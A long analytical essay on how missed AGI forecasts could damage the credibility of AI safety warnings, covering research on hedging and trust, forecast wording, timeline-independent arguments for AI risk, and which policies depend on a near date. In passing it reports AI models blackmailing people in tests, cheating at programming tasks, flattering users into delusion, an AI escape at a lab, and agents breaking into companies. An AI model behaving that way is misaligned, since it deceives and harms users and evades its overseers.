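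Hedging can also do harm, because expressing more doubt than the evidence supports is as misleading as expressing too little. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed how it communicated about vaccines in 2025, and that researchers found such subtle changes in language affected how people saw both vaccines and health authorities.

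The effect of hedging on trust may depend on who expresses the doubt. The research review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which people trusted scientists more after reading news stories in which the scientists pointed out the uncertainty in their own work. In another study, trust fell when experts contradicted each other. But a third found that doubts raised by outside researchers increased trust, so the evidence is mixed. The public hears about much of the uncertainty over AGI through quarrels, such as Gary Marcus's with Jacob Coxon. Forecasters might do better to state the doubts before a critic does.

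### When the speaker turns out to be wrong

Confidence helps a witness in court only until someone catches a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this, which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In one, 48 students read a transcript about a theft on a university campus. They found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one if the witness made no mistake, but less credible if the witness was wrong about when the thief had left the room. An unsure witness who made this mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none.

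In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness at first, but switched to the unsure one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident. A wrong date for AGI could likewise damage trust in a warning about its dangers, even when the warning doesn't depend on the date. The damage could be greater if the forecaster had sounded certain of both.

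People consider more than who was right when they judge credibility. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that a witness's credibility depended on whether they had been justified in believing what they said. This is a reason for forecasters to publish their reasoning along with their numbers, so that people can later tell a sensible mistake from a careless one.

An experiment on vaccines comes closer to public warnings. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults one of two versions of a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. One was worded with certainty and the other with uncertainty. Both groups trusted the government's representative equally at first. Trust fell in both groups after they read conflicting information, but it fell further among those who had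 seen the certain version. The difference was modest. A randomly chosen reader of the uncertain version would be more trusting than a randomly chosen reader of the certain one about 60% of the time. A researcher interviewed in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports a similar result from another study, in which the communicator had explained the uncertainty beforehand.

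The form of the hedge matters too. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told participants that an expert had predicted how far lava, a flood or a forest fire would spread. Some read that it was "unlikely" to reach a certain distance, and others that there was a "20% likelihood" or a "10–30% likelihood" that it would. They were then told that it had reached that distance. In three experiments with 780 people in total, the expert lost credibility whatever the wording, but lost more with "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with a number alone. A range was no better than a single figure.

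This evidence is limited in two ways. The format had no clear effect on whether participants would evacuate a city or how much they would pay for insurance, so the differences in credibility may not have changed what people would do. The experiments were also about unlikely events that happened, whereas a missed AGI date is a predicted event that doesn't happen. Jenkins and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a "likely" event didn't occur, and the format made no difference.

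Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested that case again as part of an experiment with 436 people. Experts who had said there was a "good chance" of a flood that never came lost more credibility than those who had called it "not entirely definite". The phrases' different meanings may explain part of the gap, because people in a pilot study took "good chance" to mean about 80% and "not entirely definite" about 70%. Jenkins and Harris think the main reason is that "good chance" makes people imagine the flood, while "not entirely definite" makes them imagine its absence.

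In the published paper, Jenkins and Harris (2020) found the same effect when the more probable outcome occurred. Shlegeris expects November 2027 to be ordinary, but he wrote of "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)", a phrase that makes people picture a catastrophe. He may therefore lose credibility even if the month is as ordinary as he expects. Wording that stresses doubt, such as "not entirely definite", is unlikely to start a movement.

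### Which forecasts does the public see?

Hedging can't protect a forecaster if the public never sees the hedged version. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970, 48 of which had expired by the end of 2020. About 43% of the forecasts didn't mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half of theirs. The forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online.

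Suppose that 43 out of 100 forecasts are unhedged and that each gets three times as many readers as a hedged one, a ratio invented for illustration. The unhedged forecasts would then account for 129 of every 186 readings, or 69%. The public would mostly see the forecasts that will look worst when their dates are missed, and might conclude that experts are overconfident even though most of them had hedged.

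Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's preference for non-scientists may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science". They may be right, but a comparison of 79 forecasts can't show that hedging caused the lack of attention. The people who didn't hedge may have been more famous, or may have predicted more dramatic things. Climate scientists also face a better-understood problem than AI forecasters do. Still, a similar selection is easy to see in AI. The title of Paul Christiano's interview omitted both the number and the condition attached to his estimate.

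Rode and Fischbeck also warn climate scientists against trying to look unanimous. A united front can make a danger seem more serious, but they think it undermines the scientists' credibility. Public disagreement about dates could help AI safety's credibility, because some respected researchers would be on record as having doubted 2027 if the year passes without AGI.

### One belief in three wordings

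Suppose that in December 2026 three forecasters all give AGI a 35% chance of arriving in 2027, a 45% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2032, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. One publishes the most likely year, another publishes a probability, and the third publishes a range. By January 2028, AGI has not arrived.

| Published wording | What the author must concede in January 2028 | What a headline would probably keep |
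|---|---|---|
| "AGI will arrive in 2027" | The prediction was wrong | "AGI will arrive in 2027" |
| "There is a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2027" | The likelier outcome happened, which counts slightly against the forecast | "AGI could arrive by 2027" |
| "There is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2032" | Nothing has failed yet, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is now 69% | "AGI could arrive as early as 2027" |

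The 69% comes from dividing the 45% left for 2028–2032 by the 65% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2027. If the third author still gives 80% for 2028–2032, they have either learned something new or failed to update.

The three authors have very different things to concede, but all three headlines contain 2027, so someone who reads only headlines will remember three people who said AGI was coming that year. The probability and the range protect their authors' credibility with people who read the article or check it later, which probably includes many officials and journalists. They do much less for the field's reputation with everyone else.

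The second author could also have said, "There is a 65% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027." This is the same forecast. An editor would be least likely to print this version, but if Jenkins and Harris are right about where words direct attention, it should do less damage to the author's credibility if 2027 ends without AGI.

Critics have a fair complaint that forecasters who give probabilities never have to admit defeat. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of one expert who saw a 10% chance of a pandemic and another who saw 70%. A pandemic would surprise the first and its absence would surprise the second, but both could still defend their forecasts either way. A single event can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so people need to see many forecasts from anyone else to hold them to account.

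### What else could limit the damage?

Forecasters could publish updates on a fixed schedule, whichever way their views have moved, and give the same measures each time. When Kokotajlo acknowledged in a post on X that progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, others announced the delay for him, and newspapers later compared a mode with a median. A regular bulletin with both figures would make those mistakes less likely. But it wouldn't have reassured the reader who lost confidence after watching the date move from 2027 to 2030, because that reader had understood the changes correctly.

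Forecasters could also publish in advance how their forecast will change if a year passes without AGI. If the 45% in the example is spread evenly over 2028–2032, their median year is 2029. A year without AGI, and with no other news, moves it to 2031. A forecaster who says this in 2026 is much harder to accuse of moving the goalposts in 2028. This idea is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it.

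Short-term forecasts build a record that people can check. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to each of 50 separate events. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about ten should happen, and the chance of fewer than five is about 2%. If the true chance of each event was 5%, fewer than five would happen about 90% of the time. So readers can identify an alarmist from 50 such forecasts, but hardly from one. In practice, the outcomes of AI forecasts tend to be correlated, so readers would need more than 50.

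Published grades are only really useful if forecasters choose the questions and the scoring rule beforehand, and preferably let someone else do the grading. In the *AI 2027* team's self-assessment, for example, the overall grade depended heavily on how the team averaged the results. Tenney and MacCoun's experiments suggest that people pay attention to calibration when they can see it, but the participants saw the whole record in a short transcript. Few voters will read a table of 50 forecasts, so grading is more likely to help with officials, funders and journalists.

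It is much less clear whether admitting a mistake restores trust. Participants in Batteux and colleagues' study and in the Undark interviewee's study saw the uncertainty before the bad news, not an apology after it. Critics can also quote an admission, as Kokotajlo discovered. But Amodei's reluctance to admit that his forecast about code had missed probably hurt him more than the miss did. The Undark interviewee argues that scientists should aim to be trustworthy rather than trusted, because they can't control whether their audience trusts them. On that view, forecasters should admit a mistake promptly even if doing so doesn't improve their credibility.

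An admission is more convincing if the forecaster has said in advance what would prompt it. In early 2025, the forum writer wrote that it would be fair to say AI safety advocates as a whole had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity didn't emerge within ten years at the most. The writer didn't think they had done so yet. Few people who warn about AI have set such a deadline, and critics can hold the writer to it in 2035.

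## Does the case for concern hold without a date?

The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on AGI arriving in a particular year, and neither do most of the policies that safety advocates want. But the case for an immediate pause in AI development depends on a near date more than its supporters admit. Political attention is also fragile, and a collapse in AI investment could do more to end it than a missed date alone would.

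### The argument without a year

In Lovely's interviews, Stuart Russell compared AI to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to start thinking about it. He argued that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control systems smarter than people, so a distant date is no reason to put off the work.

An asteroid is an easier case, though, because astronomers can calculate its orbit and people would agree that it was coming. People disagree about whether superintelligence is coming and whether it would be dangerous, so an argument about AI has to rest on probabilities.

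*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to make the case with as few assumptions as possible. It goes roughly like this:

1. People will build superintelligence eventually, since nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
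3. Even if AI improves gradually, people could slowly lose control of their own future.
4. If there is even a 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade, it calls for urgent research and precautions.

This argument isn't quite undated, because it needs that 1%, but a missed date would do little to undermine so low an estimate. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. He means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. If the five years pass without it and he learns nothing else, the chance that it arrives in the seven years after that is (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 38%.

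Ord's figures also show why an early start matters. If a reliable way to control such systems takes five years to develop, researchers who begin now have an 80% chance of finishing in time. Waiting seven years to begin would move the finish to around 2038 and lower the chance to 50%.

The work of making AI safe may take much longer than five years. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio describes two unsolved problems, which are how to control AI and how to get companies and countries to coordinate. Ord thinks an AI treaty between the United States and China is possible but will take a lot of thought. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he describes how the Americans and Soviets checked each other's cuts to their bomber fleets. They sawed the planes in half and left the pieces on the runway, where spy planes could see them. Ideas like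 that take time to develop, and Ord complains that many people who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day.

Some people held this view long before they expected AGI soon. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says the career advice organisation has argued since 2016 that AI could be catastrophic, so the concern predates ChatGPT.

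One reader of the philosopher's post disputed the 1% premise and thought the chance of superintelligence in any given decade was far below that, because today's language models can't identify and learn the abilities they lack. The reader pointed out that Ada Lovelace had already warned against exaggerated ideas of computing machines in 1843, a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer. The philosopher replied that Lovelace could have been 99% confident of hitting a hurdle and still have given rapid progress a 1% chance. Another reader started from a 25% chance of AGI within a century, which averages 2.5% a decade, cut that to 0.5% to be cautious, and thought it was still worth worrying about.

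The critic's probability of far below 1% was already hard to defend when many experts disagreed with it, and it is harder to defend now that AI has advanced faster than most researchers expected.

### Present problems and the wrong technology

An undated risk competes poorly with problems people can already see. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* noted that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and approved of the shift "for the time being". It advised them to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks because their resources were limited. A reader of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, wrote that money spent on AI safety could have gone to nuclear disarmament. If so, AI safety has to be a better use of money than the alternatives, not just a worthwhile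 one.

The usual answer is that very few people work on AI safety, so each one makes more difference. Another reader of the same post put the effective altruism movement's share at a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. Ord calculates that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Stakes that large justify some spending even if extinction is unlikely, but a minister can't work out from them how much to spend, or how much of it must be spent this year.

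It is also hard to make a technology safe before anyone knows what it will look like. Ord notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky's early work imagined one program rewriting its own code and reaching superintelligence before anyone could intervene. He says people now expect a more gradual process in which thousands of researchers and AI systems improve the next model together. Nine years before Ord wrote his essay, there were no large language models. If transformative AI is still nine years away, much of today's technical research could become obsolete too.

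That is a good objection to research on the details of current models, but a weak one to other early work, because treaties, institutions and trained people don't go out of date so easily. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", which is now a field with hundreds of practitioners. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise argues that strategies that take a long time to produce results, such as outreach to high-school students, are most valuable if AGI is a long way off.

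### Can anything refute a claim with no date?

If no year can prove the concern wrong, people could hold it forever. To prevent this, Valentine proposed in a mid-2025 post that if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today", people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

Valentine is writing about the people who worry about AI and doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. Valentine's parents had lived through warnings that the air would become unbreathable and that the population would collapse, then Y2K, then the supposed Mayan apocalypse of 2012. Valentine's father thought that people who couldn't face their own deaths projected the fear onto the world. Valentine similarly thinks that some very clever people carry distress from early childhood and describe the horror of AI to each other as a way of crying for help. These people could still be right about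 AI, which makes the distortion hard to spot, because every attempt to discuss the feeling sounds like an attempt to dismiss the danger.

Valentine also thinks the AI safety community has been trying to frighten people into action for about two decades. Fear is useful to people trapped in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, fear leaves them exhausted and in just as much danger.

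Readers objected mainly to the choice of 2028. One wrote that most people with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2032–2037, and that a test in 2028 made no sense under about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because he expected growth in computing power to slow by about 2030, after which a lack of AGI would be more informative. A third thought that working as hard as possible now and relaxing in 2028 was "exactly the wrong policy", because the danger grows as AGI gets closer.

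Valentine's defenders had a point too. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* had reached far more people than any forecast for 2035. If 2028 is uneventful, people frightened by those two works should at least ask why they heard such early dates first.

The proposal lacks a clear test, and changing the year wouldn't fix that. Valentine compared the post to a stop-loss order, which takes effect automatically, but admits to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". In January 2028, the people worried about AI would therefore have to decide for themselves whether the condition had been met. They could already argue that the world has changed too much to meet it, because since Valentine wrote, AI agents have broken into real companies and the US government has forced a company to withdraw its best models.

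A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a firmer prediction in April 2025, that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The sceptic's reasons included AI's failures at puzzles that people find easy, its small effect on productivity, and the slow progress of self-driving cars. The sceptic also described the AGI community as people "saying increasingly small numbers to each other".

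It is refreshing to see a sceptic name a date. Anyone can check the first half of the prediction, provided people agree on what AGI is. The second half is nearly impossible to check when the date arrives, because the people who think AGI is imminent in 2030 will still think so. More importantly, the undated argument is about what happens when AGI arrives, so the sceptic could be completely right without weakening it.

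*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* names two bad ways to react to a failed forecast. One is to reinterpret it, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil tends to do with his old predictions until they count as "essentially correct". The other is to postpone it, as Elon Musk does; he has promised for about seven years that self-driving Teslas are a year away. The paper concedes that moving a date once is fine, and that it is hard to say when a reasonable adjustment becomes the same mistake repeated.

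### A better version of the objection

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a stronger complaint that doesn't depend on dates. They are criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also predict something about the AI we already have, and they think the book's theory doesn't. They have an interest in the answer, because they run Mechanize, an AI company, and write that their critics tell them its work will destroy the world.

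Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien drives" in models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming tasks or flattered users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are very human. They also object to the claim that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because companies trained the models to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

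The cookie comparison is a bit unfair, since nobody repeatedly trained the colleague to appear generous. But Barnett and colleagues are right that if blackmail by an AI is evidence for the theory, years of AI behaving well must be at least some evidence against it. Counting only the bad behaviour makes the theory impossible to refute.

They argued instead that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as Microsoft can, and that people will be able to find and fix problems. The later escape at OpenAI in 2026 looks like such a problem. It shows that warnings can come before a catastrophe, as they predicted, but it happened after years of the kind of fixing they have in mind.

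The undated case is a chain of separate claims, and evidence can count against each. The first claim, as set out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), is that superhuman AI would be "goal-directed". People expect this because goal-directed systems are useful to businesses and because training may produce them by accident. Neither reason depends on a particular year. The table lists the main claims with evidence that would weaken them. The last column is a judgement.

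| Claim | What would count against it | Would a year without AGI count? |
|---|---|---|
| People will build superintelligence | AI stalls for years despite heavy investment | A little |
| It will pursue goals | Very capable AI keeps behaving like a tool, even when left to work alone | No |
| Its goals may not be the ones its makers intended | Researchers can predict how new models will behave, and the predictions hold as models improve | No |
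| People may not get a second chance | AI improves slowly, and people catch and fix each failure while it is small | A little |
| Control and agreement will take a long time | A control method works on much stronger models, or rival countries verify a treaty | No |

One of Valentine's readers offered a more specific sign for the fourth row. If algorithmic progress slowed even though AI was writing most of the code, that would suggest AI can't rapidly improve itself. The events of 2026 suggest otherwise. The most direct test would be to build superintelligence and see whether anything terrible happens, which the same reader compared to pulling the trigger to find out if a gun is loaded.

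The case for concern can be falsified even without a date. Its supporters would be more convincing if they said which results would change their minds, but they rarely do.

### Which policies need a near date?

People who disagree by decades about AGI can still want many of the same policies. In November 2025, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that independent auditors should test advanced models, that whistleblowers need more protection, and that governments should build up their own expertise. Some of them had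 looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop in July 2025 and found none.

The joint essay is good evidence that these policies can keep their support even if AGI doesn't arrive when predicted, though agreement came easily partly because nobody had to say how much to spend. *AI 2027* treats alignment research as vital because it predicts that other controls will fail against superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those controls more, so they might support spending much less on the research.

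The ratings in this table are judgements.

| Policy | Dependence on a near date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Very low | It deals with things that have already happened |
| Independent testing | Low | Current models already need it |
| Whistleblower protection | Low | It costs little and covers ordinary misconduct too |
| Government expertise | Low | Officials need it to understand AI at any speed |
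| Keeping AI out of control of critical systems | Low | Current AI is too unreliable |
| Safety research | Low for some research, higher for a crash programme | Work on current models may become obsolete |
| A treaty on superintelligence | Low to medium | It takes years to negotiate, but a distant danger is easy to postpone |
| An "off-switch" for AI development | Medium | It is expensive to build but restricts little until someone uses it |
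| An immediate pause | High | It has large costs from the first day |
| Emergency powers | Very high | Only an emergency justifies them |

MIRI (2024) proposes that governments build an "off-switch" by identifying the companies and hardware involved in advanced AI, confining that work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing on who can order a shutdown and how. MIRI ultimately wants a ban, but hopes that more people will support the off-switch because it would also help with smaller accidents. A government that had built one by 2028 wouldn't look foolish if AGI hadn't arrived.

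Incident reporting and government testing were also popular in the focus groups, so safety advocates could lose the argument about AGI's arrival and still get some of this legislation passed.

### Is a pause robust to timelines?

The leader of the protest group PauseAI US disagrees with the rating for a pause. She argues that people in AI safety talk far too much about timelines, since a strong policy shouldn't change with every new forecast. She thinks a pause makes sense in a wide range of scenarios, including if AI advances faster than expected, because it doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become since GPT-4. She has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 to spend months looking for something faster and worse. She also thinks that naming a date invites people to quibble with the forecast and ignore the danger.

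Her advice about projects is sensible, and Ord makes a similar point. He once thought there was no time to write another book about existential risk. But if a book takes five years to have an effect and there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

A pause is different because it causes a loss every year. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, each year of a pause is a loss of 2, and pausing removes that year's risk completely. A year's pause is then worthwhile if the chance that dangerous AI would have arrived that year, multiplied by the chance that its arrival causes a catastrophe, is more than 2%. Someone who thinks 10% of arrivals would end in catastrophe should support the pause only if the chance of arrival that year is above 20%. For someone who thinks 50% would, the threshold is 4%, and for someone who thinks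 95% would, it is about 2%. Ord's forecast averages about 4% a year for the next five years.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate who can ignore timelines. Someone who is almost sure that superintelligence would kill everyone has reason to support a pause regardless of when they expect it to arrive. For someone who thinks the risk is 10%, the case for a pause depends heavily on the arrival date. PauseAI's claim therefore holds for the most worried people but not for many of the officials they need to persuade.

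The cost of a pause could also be much larger than critics of AI tend to assume. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates what is best for people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it immediately gives them a longer expected life than never building it when

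(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. In many versions of the model, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before they fully deploy it.

Bostrom leaves out future generations, and someone who counts them would accept a much longer delay. The 1,400-year figure is also speculative. But his model shows a problem with any limited pause. If the best time to pause is late in AGI development, people have to know roughly when that stage will come. A pause in 2027 could use up public patience decades too early, but waiting for certainty could mean pausing too late.

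Governments could avoid relying on a forecast by tying a pause to what AI can do. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on their annual growth, or restrictions on using AI to do AI research. He prefers a moratorium, which stays in place until society decides to lift it, to a pause that ends by default. He admits that a moratorium could backfire if companies stay just below the limit while adding computing power, ready to race as soon as it lifts. If AI never reached the threshold, though, the rule would do little harm.

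### Would politicians keep listening?

Deadlines for human-level AI have passed before, but we can learn little from them about how today's politicians would react to a missed one, so any answer is a guess. Ord expects some damage when 2027 ends. He writes that forecasters may intend a named year as a median, but most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He also imagines a 2035 in which people who worry about AI have lost much of their influence because so many years have gone by without the changes they described.

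Present harms would probably keep AI on the political agenda. Fear for jobs and children doesn't depend on AGI, and if AI keeps improving, more people will have reason to complain. But legislators could respond with laws on chatbots and redundancy pay that do nothing about loss of control. Serious incidents are more relevant to catastrophic risk because they show AI acting against its makers' wishes. But their effect might fade within months, as attention to earthquakes did after Browning's forecast failed.

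Institutions seem the most durable. A testing body has staff and a budget, and a reporting law stays in force until someone repeals it, so neither depends on ministers staying frightened. This is a reason to pass modest laws while people are still alarmed, even if those laws fall well short of what the most worried people want.

A collapse in AI investment is the event most likely to end political interest. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compares such a collapse to the 2022 failure of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. An AI crash would be far larger. The post suggests that it could damage the movement by making imminent AGI seem less credible, but says it is too early to tell.

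A crash in AI share prices should change informed opinion only moderately. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and that a crash has a 30% chance of happening if AGI will arrive by then and a 50% chance if it won't. After a crash, their estimate for AGI should fall to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.20), or about 47%. Share prices can collapse because companies borrowed too much or lost customers to cheaper rivals, without AI getting any worse. Internet shares crashed in 2000, but the internet kept growing. A crash would also provide no evidence about whether superintelligence would be safe.

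The public is unlikely to be so careful. A crash would give everyone a simple story that AI had been hype all along, which is much easier to understand than a missed median forecast. The crash could also make the forecasts fail, since companies with less money would buy fewer chips and train smaller models. Forecasters could truthfully say they had assumed investment would continue, but this would sound like one of Kurzweil's excuses. A government dealing with a recession would also be reluctant to restrict an industry that was already cutting jobs.

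Safety advocates might benefit if investors and pensioners who had lost money blamed the companies that promised AGI. Those companies would also have less to spend on lobbying, and financial crises have often led to stricter regulation. But the new rules would probably focus on protecting investors. Safety advocates would have to make a deliberate effort to add anything about dangerous AI, at a time when officials were least inclined to listen to them.
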